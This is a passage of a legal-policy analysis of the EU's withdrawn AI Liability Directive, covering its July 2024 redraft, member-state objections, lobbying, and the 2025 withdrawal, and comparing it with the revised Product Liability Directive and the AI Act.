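The vague wording is harder to defend than the narrow scope. Judges in 27 countries would have had to decide what "plausible", "excessively difficult" and "reasonably accessible" meant, with little guidance from the text. Kullas and Harta note that the Commission did give examples of when a fault was reasonably likely to have influenced an output, so it could have done the same for other terms. Until the Court of Justice ruled on each term, an employer operating in several countries would have faced much of the uncertainty the directive was supposed to remove.

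Article 5 provided for the promised review of strict liability and insurance, and member states would have supplied data for it each year. The review was due five years after the transposition deadline, which was two years after entry into force. If the directive had entered into force at the end of 2024, the review would have been due at the end of 2031.

### The July 2024 redraft

The 2022 draft relied on definitions and duties in the AI Act. Once the Act was final, European Commission staff sent national governments an updated text, *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), dated 24 July. Most of the changes involved cross-references.

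| Provision | 2022 draft | July 2024 redraft |
|---|---|---|
| Article 1, scope | Did not affect the planned Digital Services Act | Same rule, with a reference to the adopted law |
| Article 2, definitions | "User" | "Deployer", with references to the final AI Act |
| Article 3, disclosure | Orders against providers, firms with a provider's duties, and users | Same rule, with updated references |
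| Article 4(2), providers | Five breaches of the AI Act | The same five, with updated references |
| Article 4(3), deployers | Use or monitoring contrary to instructions, or failure to suspend use; irrelevant input data | Use contrary to instructions; input data not relevant and sufficiently representative; failure to monitor or suspend, as a separate item |
| Article 4(4) to (7), exceptions and rebuttal | Narrower presumption in certain cases; defendant may rebut it | No change |
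| Article 5, review | Five years after the transposition deadline | No change |

The separate item on monitoring would hardly have changed the employer's position, because the 2022 draft had already included monitoring and suspension in its first item, and the final AI Act still ties monitoring to the provider's instructions. The wording on input data went further and would have given the applicant a new argument under the list for deployers. If the employer had uploaded the profiles of its current staff as a model for good candidates, and nearly all of them were men, she could have argued that the data were relevant but not representative.

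The redraft did not fix the problem that Hacker had identified with checks after the output. It kept Recital 15 and the undefined terms. Commission staff also did not add the final AI Act's new duties for developers of general-purpose AI models, the large models that can perform many different tasks. If the recruitment software had been built on such a model, the applicant could arguably have sought records from the model's developer, because the Act's final definition of a provider includes such firms. But the list of breaches for providers still referred only to the requirements for high-risk systems.

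In July 2024, the explanatory memorandum still gave its 2022 reason for postponing strict liability, which was that the AI products that could endanger the public were "not yet widely available on the market".

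## Negotiation, lobbying and withdrawal, 2022 to 2025

The proposal was almost two years old when Commission staff sent out the redraft in July 2024. Less than seven months later, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the text. The European Parliament's lead negotiator had not yet published a draft report, and neither Parliament nor the Council ever took a position on the proposal.

### Waiting for the AI Act

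Parliament gave the European Commission's proposal to its Legal Affairs Committee, with Axel Voss as rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's position. Two advisory bodies delivered opinions in 2023, but little else happened. According to Parliament's online chronology, discussions stopped until lawmakers had adopted the AI Act. The proposal relied on that law's definitions, so nobody could know exactly what it would require until the law was final.

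The delay also weakened the case for the directive. The Commission had proposed it as a package with the revised Product Liability Directive, but lawmakers adopted the product rules first, in October 2024, a few months after the AI Act. When governments then turned to the AI Liability Directive, they already had two new laws on neighbouring subjects that no court had yet applied, and could reasonably ask why they needed a third.

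Sasdelli, in *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, describes a general lack of interest among governments from the start. On 17 May 2024 their civil-law experts discussed the text in Brussels, and France later wrote that a majority had expressed major reservations about continuing. France wanted to stop the talks, which gave it a reason to describe the meeting that way. But Sweden, which supported the directive's general aim, also recalled that it and several other countries had objected to parts of the proposal and questioned the need for it.

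The Commission sent its redraft two months after that meeting. That summer, Voss worried that the directive would overlap with the new product rules, but he thought those rules left enough loopholes to justify continuing with it.

### A second impact assessment

The Legal Affairs Committee had asked Parliament's research service to review the Commission's analysis. The service commissioned Philipp Hacker, the law professor who had already called the 2022 draft half-hearted. *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024), published on 19 September, concluded that the Commission had examined too few policy options and had cut short its analysis of costs and benefits, especially for strict liability.

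He recommended a much broader law, in the form of a regulation instead of a directive. It would cover general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and ordinary software, and might combine fault-based with strict liability. According to a summary on LexBlog, the study discussed harms including discrimination, purely financial loss and damage to property used for business. Covering purely financial loss could have mattered more to the rejected job applicant with the gap in her CV than anything in the Commission's draft.

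Hacker's study proposed enlarging the directive while governments were still deciding whether they wanted one. Latvia cited the study in support of considering strict liability, particularly for AI systems that the AI Act bans. Denmark cited it as a reason for caution, fearing that a limited law on evidence would grow into a general law on software.

### Fourteen governments reply

Hungary chaired the Council's meetings in the second half of 2024. On 26 September it sent governments four questions about the European Commission's proposal, and on 17 October the Council's secretariat circulated written answers from 14 of them. Germany and Spain were not among the 14.

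| Government | Court-ordered disclosure (Article 3) | Presumption of causation (Article 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Many open questions; Austrian law generally has no such step before a lawsuit | Accepted the tool; groups at home disagreed on details |
| Belgium | A problem as drafted; no equivalent in Belgian law | Too complicated and too narrow to help victims much |
| Croatia | Seemed reasonable | Agreed |
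| Czechia | Condition for third-party evidence seemed reasonable | Simplify considerably |
| Denmark | Align with the EU's trade secrets law | Go no further than a presumption |
| Finland | Strongly opposed before a lawsuit | Very difficult to understand; simplify |
| France | French law already covers most of it | Too imprecise and complex |
| Italy | Hard to reconcile with Italian law | Keep, unless it becomes disguised strict liability |
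| Latvia | Claimants should always ask the defendant first | Consider strict liability as well |
| Lithuania | May go further than necessary | Could stay, with fewer conditions |
| Netherlands | Less detail, more discretion for judges | Supported the tool, not its conditions |
| Poland | Evidence from third parties would be too hard for victims to get | Test for lower-risk systems too vague |
| Portugal | Described its existing rules | No comment |
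| Sweden | No need for it | Remove |

Only France asked in writing for the talks to stop. Most of the others criticised the text and many suggested changes, but their suggestions conflicted.

Member states objected for opposite reasons to Article 3, which would have let people seek evidence before suing. Belgian law has no concept of a "potential claimant", and Lithuanian courts can order disclosure only once someone has sued. France and Sweden objected that their judges can already order evidence before a trial in some circumstances.

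The Dutch government went further in its reply and predicted that the directive would make life harder for claimants in the Netherlands. It gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair, either because the software failed to recognise the chair or because the software recognised it but the steering failed. Article 4 left the claimant to prove that the software was to blame, which the government thought few people could do. It proposed a presumption of causation covering every step from the defendant's fault to the damage. It also wanted to delete the exceptions because it expected defendants to prolong cases by arguing over them.

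The fear of a heavier burden seems overstated, because the Commission's draft let countries keep rules that favoured claimants more. But the vacuum cleaner example shows that the link claimants would still have had to prove under ordinary rules could be hard to establish, even when a machine causes plain physical damage.

Czechia had a similar worry. Czech law already makes some defendants pay even when they are not at fault, for example for damage from vehicles or from running a business, and the government feared that special rules on fault would draw attention away from these better routes. It also said it could not judge the proposal without any experience of such cases. The Commission had admitted the same lack of cases in 2022, and two years later no government cited a claim that had failed because the directive was not in place.

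Denmark's objection bears most directly on safety. It wanted the directive to cover only high-risk systems. It argued that if the presumption applied to all AI, suppliers of less risky systems would feel pressure to pay for safeguards that the AI Act requires only of high-risk ones. In the usual economic case for liability, that pressure is a benefit as long as the safeguards are worth their cost. But Denmark saw it as a threat to the AI Act's sorting of systems by risk, in which regulators, not courts, decide who must take which precautions.

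France thought the directive was unnecessary because its own general law of fault had adapted to new technologies before and would do so again. It also objected that the draft was out of date because it left out developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, on whom the final AI Act had placed new duties. The two objections fit together badly as legal criticism, since an unnecessary law does not need to cover more firms, but both served the goal of ending the talks.

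### Hungary tries a shorter text

Within days the Hungarian chair responded to the most common complaint with a draft that cut Article 4 to a fraction of its length. The draft, in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency Discussion Paper on the AI Liability Directive Proposal* (2024), removed the separate rules for high-risk and other systems, the list of five breaches for providers, and the exceptions that would have let defendants escape the presumption. It also removed the words "duty of care" and "reasonably likely". Claimants would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

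This rule was simpler and broader, because it dropped the exceptions that had made the Commission's text hard to read but had also limited its scope. The job applicant could have relied on any fault by the developer, including selling the software to a client it knew would leave it unattended. The change would have met some of the Belgian and Dutch criticisms. It would also have moved the text away from the positions of Denmark, which wanted fewer systems covered, and Sweden, which rejected statutory presumptions because Swedish judges are free to weigh evidence as they see fit.

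The governments discussed the paper on 11 November. Bertuzzi (2024), in *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*, reported that a large share of them saw no added value in the directive, and that France, Italy and Denmark were especially vocal against it. In written replies three weeks earlier, Italy had accepted the presumption on conditions and Denmark had asked for a narrower scope. Either the two governments had hardened their positions or their replies had understated their opposition.

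### Doubts in Parliament

Voss, by contrast, argued in the Legal Affairs Committee on 5 December 2024 for a regulation in place of the directive, because 27 national versions would leave the rules fragmented. Members disagreed about whether the EU should harmonise this area at all. Voss consulted interested groups early in 2025, and the committee held a public hearing on 30 January. He planned to publish his draft report on 4 June 2025 and have the whole Parliament vote on it in February 2026.

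A second committee, on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), had the right to give an opinion. Its rapporteur, the Polish conservative Kosma Złotowski, rejected the text outright in a draft published in January 2025. Euronews' *European Parliament to grill Commission over ditched AI liability rules* reported that he called it "premature and unnecessary". He wanted to see the effects of the revised Product Liability Directive first. Several other political groups also criticised the proposal.

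By the end of January the directive had an active rapporteur but few allies. One ally, at least formally, was Poland, which had taken over from Hungary as chair of the Council on 1 January and told Parliament that it was interested in continuing.

### What the lobbies asked for

Insurance Europe, a federation of 39 national associations whose members collect about 95% of Europe's insurance premiums, called for the directive's withdrawal in a January 2025 position paper. It argued mainly that the revised Product Liability Directive already covered AI and software, and that lawmakers should wait to see its effects.

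The federation also objected to particular rules. It argued that the "plausibility" test for obtaining evidence was so vague that it could bring in something like American discovery, in which each side can demand large numbers of documents from the other. It said that this, together with new EU rules on collective lawsuits and the growth of outside funding for litigation, would produce more claims, some of them abusive, and that insurers might then raise premiums or refuse cover. The federation put no figure on the increase. The Commission had estimated the increase from the proof rules at less than 0.04% of total premiums.

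The insurers also set out what they wanted if the directive survived:

- coverage of high-risk systems only, and only of actual failures of those systems
- stricter conditions for disclosure and objective criteria for the presumption of causation
- a directive, not the regulation that Voss proposed
- no compulsory insurance, either now or after the planned review

They argued that insurers lacked the data to price compulsory cover for such varied risks. They also warned that firms forced to buy cover might take too few precautions because the insurer would pay. Insurance does have this effect, although insurers normally limit it with deductibles and higher premiums for careless customers.

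*Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* (Kroet, 2025) reports that technology companies' main argument was also that the revised product rules already dealt with liability. When the Commission announced the withdrawal, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, welcomed it and asked the Commission to review its other planned digital laws and concentrate on simplifying existing ones.

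Consumer groups had supported the planned rules. In April 2025 the European Consumer Organisation, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, the Mozilla Foundation and others wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* reports that they urged her to start drafting new liability rules for AI providers immediately.

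The insurers asked the Commission to drop the directive a month before it did so. The civil-society groups wrote two months after the withdrawal was announced, asking for a new law instead of the old text. This is understandable, because consumer groups had wanted more than the directive offered ever since the 2021 consultation. But it meant that the 2022 compromise had only lukewarm support against determined opposition.

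### The withdrawal

The European Commission adopted its 2025 work programme on 11 February and presented it to Parliament the next day. The programme's annex, *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), listed 37 proposals for withdrawal within six months, with the AI Liability Directive at number 32. The Commission gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement" and promised to assess whether to make another proposal or choose another approach.

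After the announcement, the Commission indicated that the proposal could survive if Parliament and the Council committed to working on it extensively over the coming year. On 18 February the leading members of each political group in IMCO voted to continue, though the committee's own rapporteur wanted it withdrawn. Andreas Schwab, a German from Voss's centre-right group, suggested concentrating on the AI Act and revisiting the issue in two years. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had co-led Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, called the withdrawal disappointing.

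The governments showed less interest in the offer. Euronews reported in February that they did not even plan to discuss the withdrawal among their experts.

On 20 May IMCO voted 32 to 15 to adopt an opinion rejecting the Commission's text, as reported in Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. IMCO also called on the Legal Affairs Committee to propose that the whole Parliament reject the text. The opinion did not bind Voss's committee, but it showed that he would struggle to find a majority.

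Virkkunen defended the decision before the Legal Affairs Committee in 2025. She said she still wanted liability rules that would create a true single market, but the EU should probably apply the AI Act in full before drafting them. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, almost eight months after announcing the decision.

The one remaining way to reverse the decision was for Parliament or the Council to challenge it in the EU Court of Justice. As Frattone had pointed out on Verfassungsblog that May, the Court would probably have upheld any withdrawal with an adequate justification. On 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee rejected a proposal to sue, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

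### Why the Commission gave up

The documents show that many governments did not want the directive. Four months before the withdrawal, France had asked for the talks to end. Sweden wanted both main provisions removed, and Finland could not support Article 3 as drafted. At least four governments representing more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law in the Council by declining to support it. France, Italy, Denmark, Finland and Sweden together have about a third of the population. The Netherlands, which backed the aims but not the text, would have taken them past the threshold.

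The overlap with product liability law is better seen as part of this explanation than as an alternative to it. Austria doubted that the directive would matter much in practice alongside the new product rules, and Belgium would have preferred to add AI provisions to those rules. The insurers, the technology lobby and Złotowski also cited the overlap. The Commission had known about it since 2022, because it wrote both proposals. By late 2024, however, the product rules were law, and opponents could propose waiting to see how they worked.

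But reluctance alone does not explain the timing of the withdrawal. The Commission had heard the objections in May 2024 and still sent out a redraft in July. No government had voted, and the Polish chair was willing to continue. In the same annex, the Commission kept other stalled proposals, such as the 2013 financial transaction tax and the 2018 plan to end seasonal clock changes. It said it was withdrawing several proposals because they were "blocked", but did not use that word for AI liability.

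The Commission's own agenda had changed since July. A new Commission took office in December 2024, promising to cut regulation and make Europe more competitive. Insurance Europe appealed to that promise in its January paper, so the policy was public before the withdrawal. On 14 February Virkkunen told the Financial Times that the Commission was dropping the proposal in order to boost competitiveness by cutting bureaucracy, according to Kowatek's *Europe denies dropping AI liability rules under pressure from Trump*. Three days earlier, the annex had given lack of agreement as the reason.

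The Commission's later explanations varied again. On 18 February one of its officials, Ioana Mazilescu, told IMCO that the main reason was the difficulty of the file. Virkkunen later told the Legal Affairs Committee that the directive would have led to fragmented rules. That criticism is fair, since the directive left most of tort law to national governments, but it is an odd reason for withdrawal because the same 27 national systems remain without the directive. Voss had proposed a regulation to solve the fragmentation, though the governments that disliked a modest change to their court procedures would hardly have accepted it.

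These reasons are compatible. The most likely account is that opposition among governments made the directive easy to abandon, and the simplification drive gave the Commission a reason to do so that February. The evidence for the first part is the governments' own letters. The second part is inferred from Virkkunen's statement and the order of events, since no published record of the Commission's internal discussion settles the matter. "No foreseeable agreement" was also a convenient written justification, because the Court would ask for one if anyone sued.

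Voss blamed the technology industry. He told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the reason for the withdrawal "likely lies in pressure from industry lobbyists" and that the Commission had caved. He was inferring the cause from the result, and he offered no evidence that Commission officials had meant to keep the proposal until companies persuaded them otherwise. Insurers did ask for the withdrawal, and they justified it with the same policy that Virkkunen later cited, but this doesn't show that lobbying changed the decision.

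Others saw American influence in the withdrawal, but a speech by the US vice-president, JD Vance, is unlikely to have prompted it. Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and the Commission presented its work programme the next day. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had also promised at the summit to cut red tape. But the Commission adopted the programme on the day Vance spoke, and officials could hardly have compiled 37 withdrawals, each with a reason, in response to a speech that same day.

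Broader American pressure is harder to rule out. Donald Trump had returned to office three weeks earlier, and the Commission had good reason to avoid new quarrels over technology rules. Frattone thinks that US opposition may have influenced the decision but that the proposal's future already looked poor before the summit. Mindy Duffourc, a law professor at Maastricht, takes the same view in the university's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, writing that the directive was always "on shaky ground". The dates support them, since every major objection the Commission could cite, from governments and from IMCO's rapporteur, was in writing before Vance spoke.

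### The argument returns in October 2026

The Commission gave a further account on 22 October 2026, during Parliament's debate in Strasbourg on the global governance of AI. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told members who had asked for the directive's revival that the Commission had supported it, but that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council to take this forward". According to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026), he added that Parliament and the Council had reached no agreement and that nobody expected one soon.

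The first point matches the governments' comments of 2024. The second is true but incomplete, because Parliament and the Council had never begun negotiating with each other. Parliament's vote was still a year away when the Commission announced the withdrawal. Síkela also left out the simplification drive, which Virkkunen had put first in 2025.

The debate split the parties that support von der Leyen. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered the testing and development of AI, and accused the Commission of scrapping rules to please Trump. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that Socialists and Greens were living on a different planet and that the AI Act was already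 a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

Voss, from the same centre-right group as Kokalari, proposed international AI inspections modelled on nuclear safeguards, with liability requirements among the rules. So there was also disagreement within the largest party. Six years earlier, Parliament had backed its own, much stricter draft regulation almost without opposition.

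Those who advise waiting for the AI Act have also pushed back the date. In February 2025 Schwab spoke of looking again in two years, in February 2027. Since then the EU has adopted the AI omnibus, a package of amendments that Kokalari helped to steer through Parliament and that delayed a core part of the AI Act. If new liability rules must wait until the whole Act applies, as Virkkunen suggested, they will be delayed too.

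## The view that existing EU law is enough

Those who welcomed the withdrawal argue that the EU already has the laws it needs. The AI Act requires firms to reduce risks before anyone gets hurt, and the revised Product Liability Directive makes producers pay if a product still injures someone. On this view, a third law for the same systems would mean more lawsuits and legal fees for little extra protection.

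Supporters of this view stress different parts of it. Commissioner Síkela cited both laws in the October 2026 debate, but Soares reports that he claimed only that they cover certain aspects of liability. Arba Kokalari based her case on competition, arguing that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese ones and that the EU has to lead in building AI if it wants to shape the rules for it.

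Business groups' main argument is cost. The insurers and technology companies that lobbied against the AI Liability Directive wanted to see the effects of the new product liability rules first. According to DIHK's *Product liability extended*, a notice from Germany's chambers of commerce, those rules alone are likely to make people more willing to sue, and they do not cap damages. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, also drew attention to the costs for manufacturers, especially component makers, in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

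The argument depends mainly on the product rules, because the AI Act compensates nobody.

### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules. Claimants still have to prove damage, a defect and a causal link, but not fault. The biggest change for AI is that software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device, in the cloud or as a subscription service. The directive also removes the €500 threshold for property damage claims.

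The directive still does not treat information as a product, so it does not cover the content of an e-book. It does not settle whether this exclusion extends to a chatbot's answers. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, the injured user will say that the software malfunctioned, and the company may reply that the harm came from information.

The manufacturer is the firm that develops a product, whether for sale or its own use, or sells it under its own name. A provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer. If a robot maker buys faulty vision software, the injured person can recover the full sum from either the robot maker or the software company. Neither can limit this liability by contract, and member states may not cap it, although Parliament wanted a cap in 2020.

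If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the firm that stores and ships the product can be liable. Distributors and some online platforms are liable only if they fail to name a responsible company in the EU, or their own supplier, within a month.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes its manufacturer. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, infers that this rule would cover a business that rebuilds an open-source program and sells the result. It could also cover a company that retrains someone else's AI model for a new and riskier purpose.

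Deployers are mostly outside the directive. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who drafts letters to clients with ChatGPT. The adviser does not become a manufacturer, and the ordinary rules still apply to mistakes in her letters. The cleaning company in the stroller example would not be liable under the directive either, unless it had put its own name on the robots or substantially modified them.

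### How close the defect test comes to negligence

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including the product's design, foreseeable misuse, the needs of its intended users and any ability it has to learn after sale. Warnings cannot make an unsafe product safe, but the release of a better version does not by itself show that the old one was defective.

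Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable without having been careless, but how much this differs from negligence in practice depends on the kind of flaw. If one glass bottle in a million explodes, a court can compare it with the others, and the manufacturer is liable however good its quality control was. Software rarely has such flaws, because every copy is the same. If a cleaning robot's vision software confuses a patterned stroller with a banner, every robot in the fleet has the same flaw, and the court has to decide whether the design is safe enough, which is similar to the question in a negligence case.

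The robot maker will say that no vision system is perfect and that human drivers hit more strollers, while the father will say that a few more tests with patterned objects would have exposed the flaw. They would argue much the same things in a negligence case. If the maker persuades the court, it owes the father nothing, whereas in most member states a car's owner would have to pay simply because the car had hit the stroller.

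The defect test is still stricter than negligence. A product that is less safe than people are entitled to expect is defective even if the manufacturer tested it as thoroughly as a reasonable firm would. One recital states that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Taken literally, this would come close to strict liability for systems that learn. But recitals do not bind courts as articles do, and the relevant article lists the ability to learn as only one of many circumstances to consider.

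### Disclosure and presumptions

Once a claimant has sued and made the claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. Trade secrets receive much the same protection as under the withdrawn proposal. The court can also make the defendant compile new documents from its records and present them in an understandable form. This partly answers Hacker's doubt that claimants and judges could follow paperwork written for engineers.

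The right to evidence in the revised Product Liability Directive covers all products, not just high-risk AI systems. Defendants can also ask claimants for evidence, an option Kullas and Harta had found lacking in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. But the revised directive gives no right to evidence before a lawsuit or from firms that are not part of it, and leaves both to national law. A claimant who does not know which company to sue therefore gets less help than the AI Liability Directive would have given.

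The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered
- the claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to protect against the risk of that damage
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage

The safety rules include requirements that a product be able to log its operation. A missing logging function can therefore lead a court to presume a defect, which narrows the gap Hacker found in the AI Liability Directive for developers without records.

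Courts must presume the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. A broader presumption applies where proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because the case involves machine learning. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works or prove that the difficulties are excessive. This helps claimants considerably in countries where judges normally require near certainty. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

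How much this would help the father depends on what went wrong. If the vision software misread the scene, the control interface failed or the maker did not supply a necessary safety update, the robot maker is liable for the baby's injury and the stroller. The father can also claim for his own psychological trauma if doctors recognise it as an illness and national law allows claims by indirect victims. If a hacker exploited a weakness that made the robot unsafe, the maker still owes the full amount. But if the cleaning company ignored an available update, or its supervisor was not watching, the father has to bring a fault-based claim against that company under national law. The Commission has withdrawn the rules it drafted to make such claims easier to prove.

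### Defences and the open-source exclusion

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. Software makers can rarely use this defence, because they remain liable for defective updates, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety, as long as they control the software.

A manufacturer can also avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. This defence could matter when an AI agent causes damage while its developer is still testing it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) says that recent incidents have intensified the debate over who is responsible in that situation.

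The most contested exemption is the state-of-the-art defence, also called the development risk defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was on the market and under the manufacturer's control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the firm knew. If a little-read paper had already shown that this type of vision software confuses patterned objects, the robot maker could not use the defence, even if it had never read the paper.

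The defence covers only flaws that nobody could have discovered, so it does not protect developers from liability for known flaws that they cannot fix. Developers know that language models sometimes state falsehoods with confidence, so they cannot claim that this problem was undiscoverable. They would have to argue instead that the model is not defective because people are not entitled to expect one without errors. The defence is more useful to developers when a system behaves in a way that no researcher had foreseen. If it succeeds, the injured person bears the loss unless another rule provides compensation.

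Member states can keep existing laws that exclude the defence. They can add new exclusions only for specific categories of products, and only if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 countries, reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence. Hungary limits it for medicines that patients use as instructed. Germany allows it except for genetically engineered products.

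The directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity, because the EU did not want to hamper research. If a company builds a hobbyist's open-source project into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in the code and the hobbyist is not. The exclusion does not apply if the supplier charges for the software, or takes personal data for purposes other than making it more secure or compatible.

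Offering software free of charge does not automatically make it non-commercial. Januschewsky, who was about to release an app, thought the directive would probably cover a free tool on a company's website, but was not certain. It is also unclear whether the directive covers companies that publish the weights of their AI models, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, to attract customers for paid services. The exclusion refers to openly shared source code and does not mention weights. It would be odd if a large developer could avoid product liability by giving its model away, but a court will have to decide.

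### From 9 December 2026, but not everywhere

The new rules apply to products that firms first supply or put into service in the EU from 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith, a correction changed the published wording from "after 9 December" to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which leave the status of software uncertain.

Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out that a substantial modification or update can bring an older product under the new regime. Continuous learning by an AI system can have the same effect under the directive. Where safety law sets no threshold for a substantial modification, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment did not foresee, and it must increase or change the hazard. A developer that only fixes bugs in a 2025 model would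 therefore stay under the old law. Claims normally expire ten years after a product goes on the market, so courts could be applying both regimes into the late 2030s.

Member states also have to write the directive into their own law. By Reed Smith's count in late summer 2026, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, and seven more, including France and Ireland, had taken only first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress.

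Germany has since joined the countries that are ready. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October, and the official gazette published it on 27 October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, calls the law the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. Austria published a draft on 23 October and closed its consultation on 12 November, but according to Januschewsky, the government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

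Delay in passing national law matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. An Austrian judge would have to apply the old statute, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows. The claimant might be able to sue the Austrian state for legislating late, but that is a poor substitute for suing the manufacturer. Part of the "existing law" that the argument relies on will not be in force on 9 December in Austria, and probably in several other countries.

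National versions of the new Product Liability Directive should be more alike than those of the AI Liability Directive would have been, because states may not be stricter or more lenient than the new directive unless it lets them. Some differences are appearing anyway. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make the broader presumption easier to trigger. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) also expects some divergence in procedural rules, and warns that it will take time for court decisions to clarify the law.

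### What the AI Act adds

Under the AI Act, regulators can act before anyone has suffered harm, whereas people can claim damages only after they have been harmed. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and firms that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the maximum is €15 million or 3%.

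According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, can now demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, and require developers to reduce the risks or take a model off the market. Developers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission withdrew, had no list of breaches for these developers, so existing law goes further on this point.

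EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the omnibus also settled that the AI Office supervises systems, such as chatbots, that a developer has built on its own general-purpose model. The exceptions include law enforcement, border management, the courts and finance.

But the same omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which the argument relies on for much of the prevention of harm. The delay for the main list of high-risk uses is 16 months, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026). The European Parliament approved the omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026.

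| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| First eight banned practices | February 2025 |
| Enforcement against developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI that creates non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education | 2 December 2027 |
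| Duties for high-risk AI in products that other safety laws cover | August 2028 |

The delay also weakens the product rules. Courts presume a product is defective if the claimant shows that it breaks a mandatory safety rule, but a rule that does not yet apply cannot support that presumption. The delay weakens fault-based claims too, because national courts can use the AI Act's duties as a benchmark for what a careful firm would have done, as Frattone notes on Verfassungsblog.

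Virkkunen wanted to see the AI Act apply in full before drafting new liability rules, which on the current timetable will not happen before August 2028. That date may not be the relevant one for the cleaning robot, because the omnibus exempted machinery from direct application of the AI Act and allowed the Commission to add AI requirements under separate machinery legislation.

Fines also do not help the person who was harmed. Brando Benifei made this point in his interview with Jahangir, and Frattone adds that the Act gives individuals little beyond a right to an explanation and a right to complain to the authorities. The European Commission's public guide to the law, *AI Act*, gives unfair hiring decisions as an example of the harm the Act should address, but a rejected applicant has to seek compensation under other laws.

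### The harms left out

Supporters of existing law have a good case on physical injury, but a weaker one on other kinds of harm. Kim van Sparrentak asked in the October debate why AI companies get away with harm when the maker of an exploding phone charger has to pay. From 9 December the same directive covers both. It is better for an injured person than the withdrawn directive because it doesn't require proof of fault.

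| Harm | Revised Product Liability Directive | What remains under other law |
|---|---|---|
| Death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological injury | Covered, including lost income | Fault-based claims everywhere; strict liability for some dangers, such as cars in most countries |
| Private property, or property in mixed use | Covered, except the defective product itself | Fault-based claims; contract claims for the product itself |
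| Property used only for business | Not covered | Fault-based claims; contract claims against the seller |
| Loss of private data | Covered, including recovery costs | Depends on whether national law treats data as property |
| Loss of data used for work, even partly | Not covered | Same uncertainty; contract claims |
| Purely financial loss | Not covered | Recoverable like other losses in France; in Germany usually only if the defendant broke a protective statute or a contract |
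| Discrimination | Not covered by itself | Equality law, mainly against employers and sellers; tort law in some cases |
| Invasion of privacy and other personality rights | Not covered by itself | EU data protection law; national law on personality rights |

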